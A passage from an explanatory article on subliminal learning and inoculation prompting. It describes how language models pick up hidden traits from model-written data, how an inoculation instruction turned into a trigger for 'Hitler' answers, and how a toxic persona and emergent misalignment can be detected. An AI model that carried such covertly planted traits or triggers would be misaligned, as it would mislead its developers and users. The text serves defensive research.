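The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student has different parameters, its $J$ is also different and the guarantee fails.

The argument covers only a small step and doesn't establish how strong the trait will be. Also, in most experiments the teacher gets its trait from an instruction, which leaves its parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed addition to the teacher's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce.

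*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment with small models in which the teacher's numbers were replaced with random draws. The draws preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, but the resulting lists still transmitted 40–92% of the effect. Much of the signal was therefore in how often each number occurred across the dataset, which can't be seen by reading individual lists.

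### Inoculation prompting

When most of the bad examples also teach something useful, deleting them means the model doesn't learn it. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad trait. After training, the developer removes the instruction and hopes that the model no longer shows the trait.

Suppose a developer wants a playful chatbot, but all the playful training examples are also too brief. Without an instruction, the model might give a brief answer a probability of 0.1. The penalty would be −log 0.1, or 2.3, and training would push the model strongly towards brevity. If the training prompt asks for brevity, the probability might already be 0.9 and the penalty only 0.1, so the model has little left to learn. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this method on playfulness and brevity in *Inoculation Prompting* and found that the model kept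 almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, give a similar explanation and find that the instruction must fit the trait. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to about 3%.

But the instruction can become a trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler answers with an instruction asking for an unexpected character, most of the models stopped naming Hitler in the ordinary test. With the instruction present, they named him almost every time, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character often triggered the Hitler answers.

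### What labelling errors cost

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to weaken this link between instruction and trait. They built six datasets in which most examples combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Their stratified method takes the 5% of examples without the unwanted trait and repeats them until they make up 25% of training. These clean examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, while the rest get the inoculation instruction.

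The researchers then measured leakage, which is how strongly the unwanted trait shows in answers to prompts that don't ask for it. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100, and leakage is the average score over six kinds of prompt, so a leakage of 22 doesn't mean that 22% of answers are bad.

To simulate a classifier's mistakes, the researchers replaced some of the supposedly clean examples with bad ones. The last column is an estimate from the published counts:

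| Share of "clean" examples that were bad | Leakage | Increase | Share of all bad examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | | 0% |
| 5% | 29.7 | 7.3 | About 0.3% |
| 25% | 43.8 | 21.4 | About 1.6% |
| 50% | 58.9 | 36.5 | About 3.2% |

There were only 250 distinct clean examples, so a 5% error rate means about 12 bad ones, each repeated five times. A classifier with 99.7% recall could let that many through. At a 50% error rate, leakage was higher than with ordinary inoculation, where the paper's figures average about 53.

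The opposite mistake, putting clean examples under the inoculation instruction, hardly mattered. Leakage fell by 2.3 points when half of the examples under the instruction were clean. Developers who use this method should therefore treat an example as clean only when they are confident that it is.

These errors were random, but a real classifier would tend to miss the subtle cases, as filters do with web text. A model might learn less of the trait from subtle examples, but the results with subtly wrong advice suggest that it could learn just as much. Inoculation also requires a developer to know which trait to name, so it can't be used for a list of numbers with no visible fault.

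### Checks on the whole dataset and the finished model

A record of where training data came from can reveal risks that can't be seen in the examples themselves. For model-written data, the record should include which model wrote the text and what instructions it was given. Traits rarely passed between different models through numbers, so a developer could reduce the risk by generating such data with a model unrelated to the one being trained.

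This would protect less well for ordinary prose, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a finding that natural-language text can carry a trait between different kinds of model. The paper also reports that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly as each student taught the next, so the record should go back more than one generation. The evidence for provenance checks is indirect, because these studies measured how traits spread and did not test whether keeping records would stop them.

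A developer can also compare the frequencies in a dataset with those in text the same model generates without special instructions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the teacher's first numbers became less varied as transmission grew stronger. This comparison might show that the data is unusual, but not which trait it carries.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its starting model gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues found that when insecure code or bad health advice made up 5% of a dataset, activity in the toxic persona feature rose substantially, but the model gave no misaligned answers in the behavioural test. Misaligned answers first appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The same feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the others.

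The researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, which made the task easier. They also ranked the features by their activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without any questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone would have had to examine those 100 features to notice them. Longer fine-tuning might also change the model too much for this kind of comparison.

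Internal changes can also be ambiguous, because they can show what a model's trait is about without showing whether the model likes or dislikes it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 student models trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher model's trait, such as a favourite colour. The shift was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated the subject of the trait. A behavioural test did reveal the difference. Students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of sampled answers, compared with 3% for students of a crimson-hating teacher.

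Behavioural tests have to cover more than the expected trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher model's own trait, so a test for a preference for one colour may miss a shift towards another.

The tests should also resemble the training data. The coding instruction revealed misalignment that didn't appear with plain questions, and the wolf preference nearly disappeared without the training system prompt. Testers can use Li and colleagues' distance measure to choose prompts, since the prompts closest to the training data drew the worst answers. This requires access to the fine-tuning data, which someone who downloads a finished model often doesn't have.
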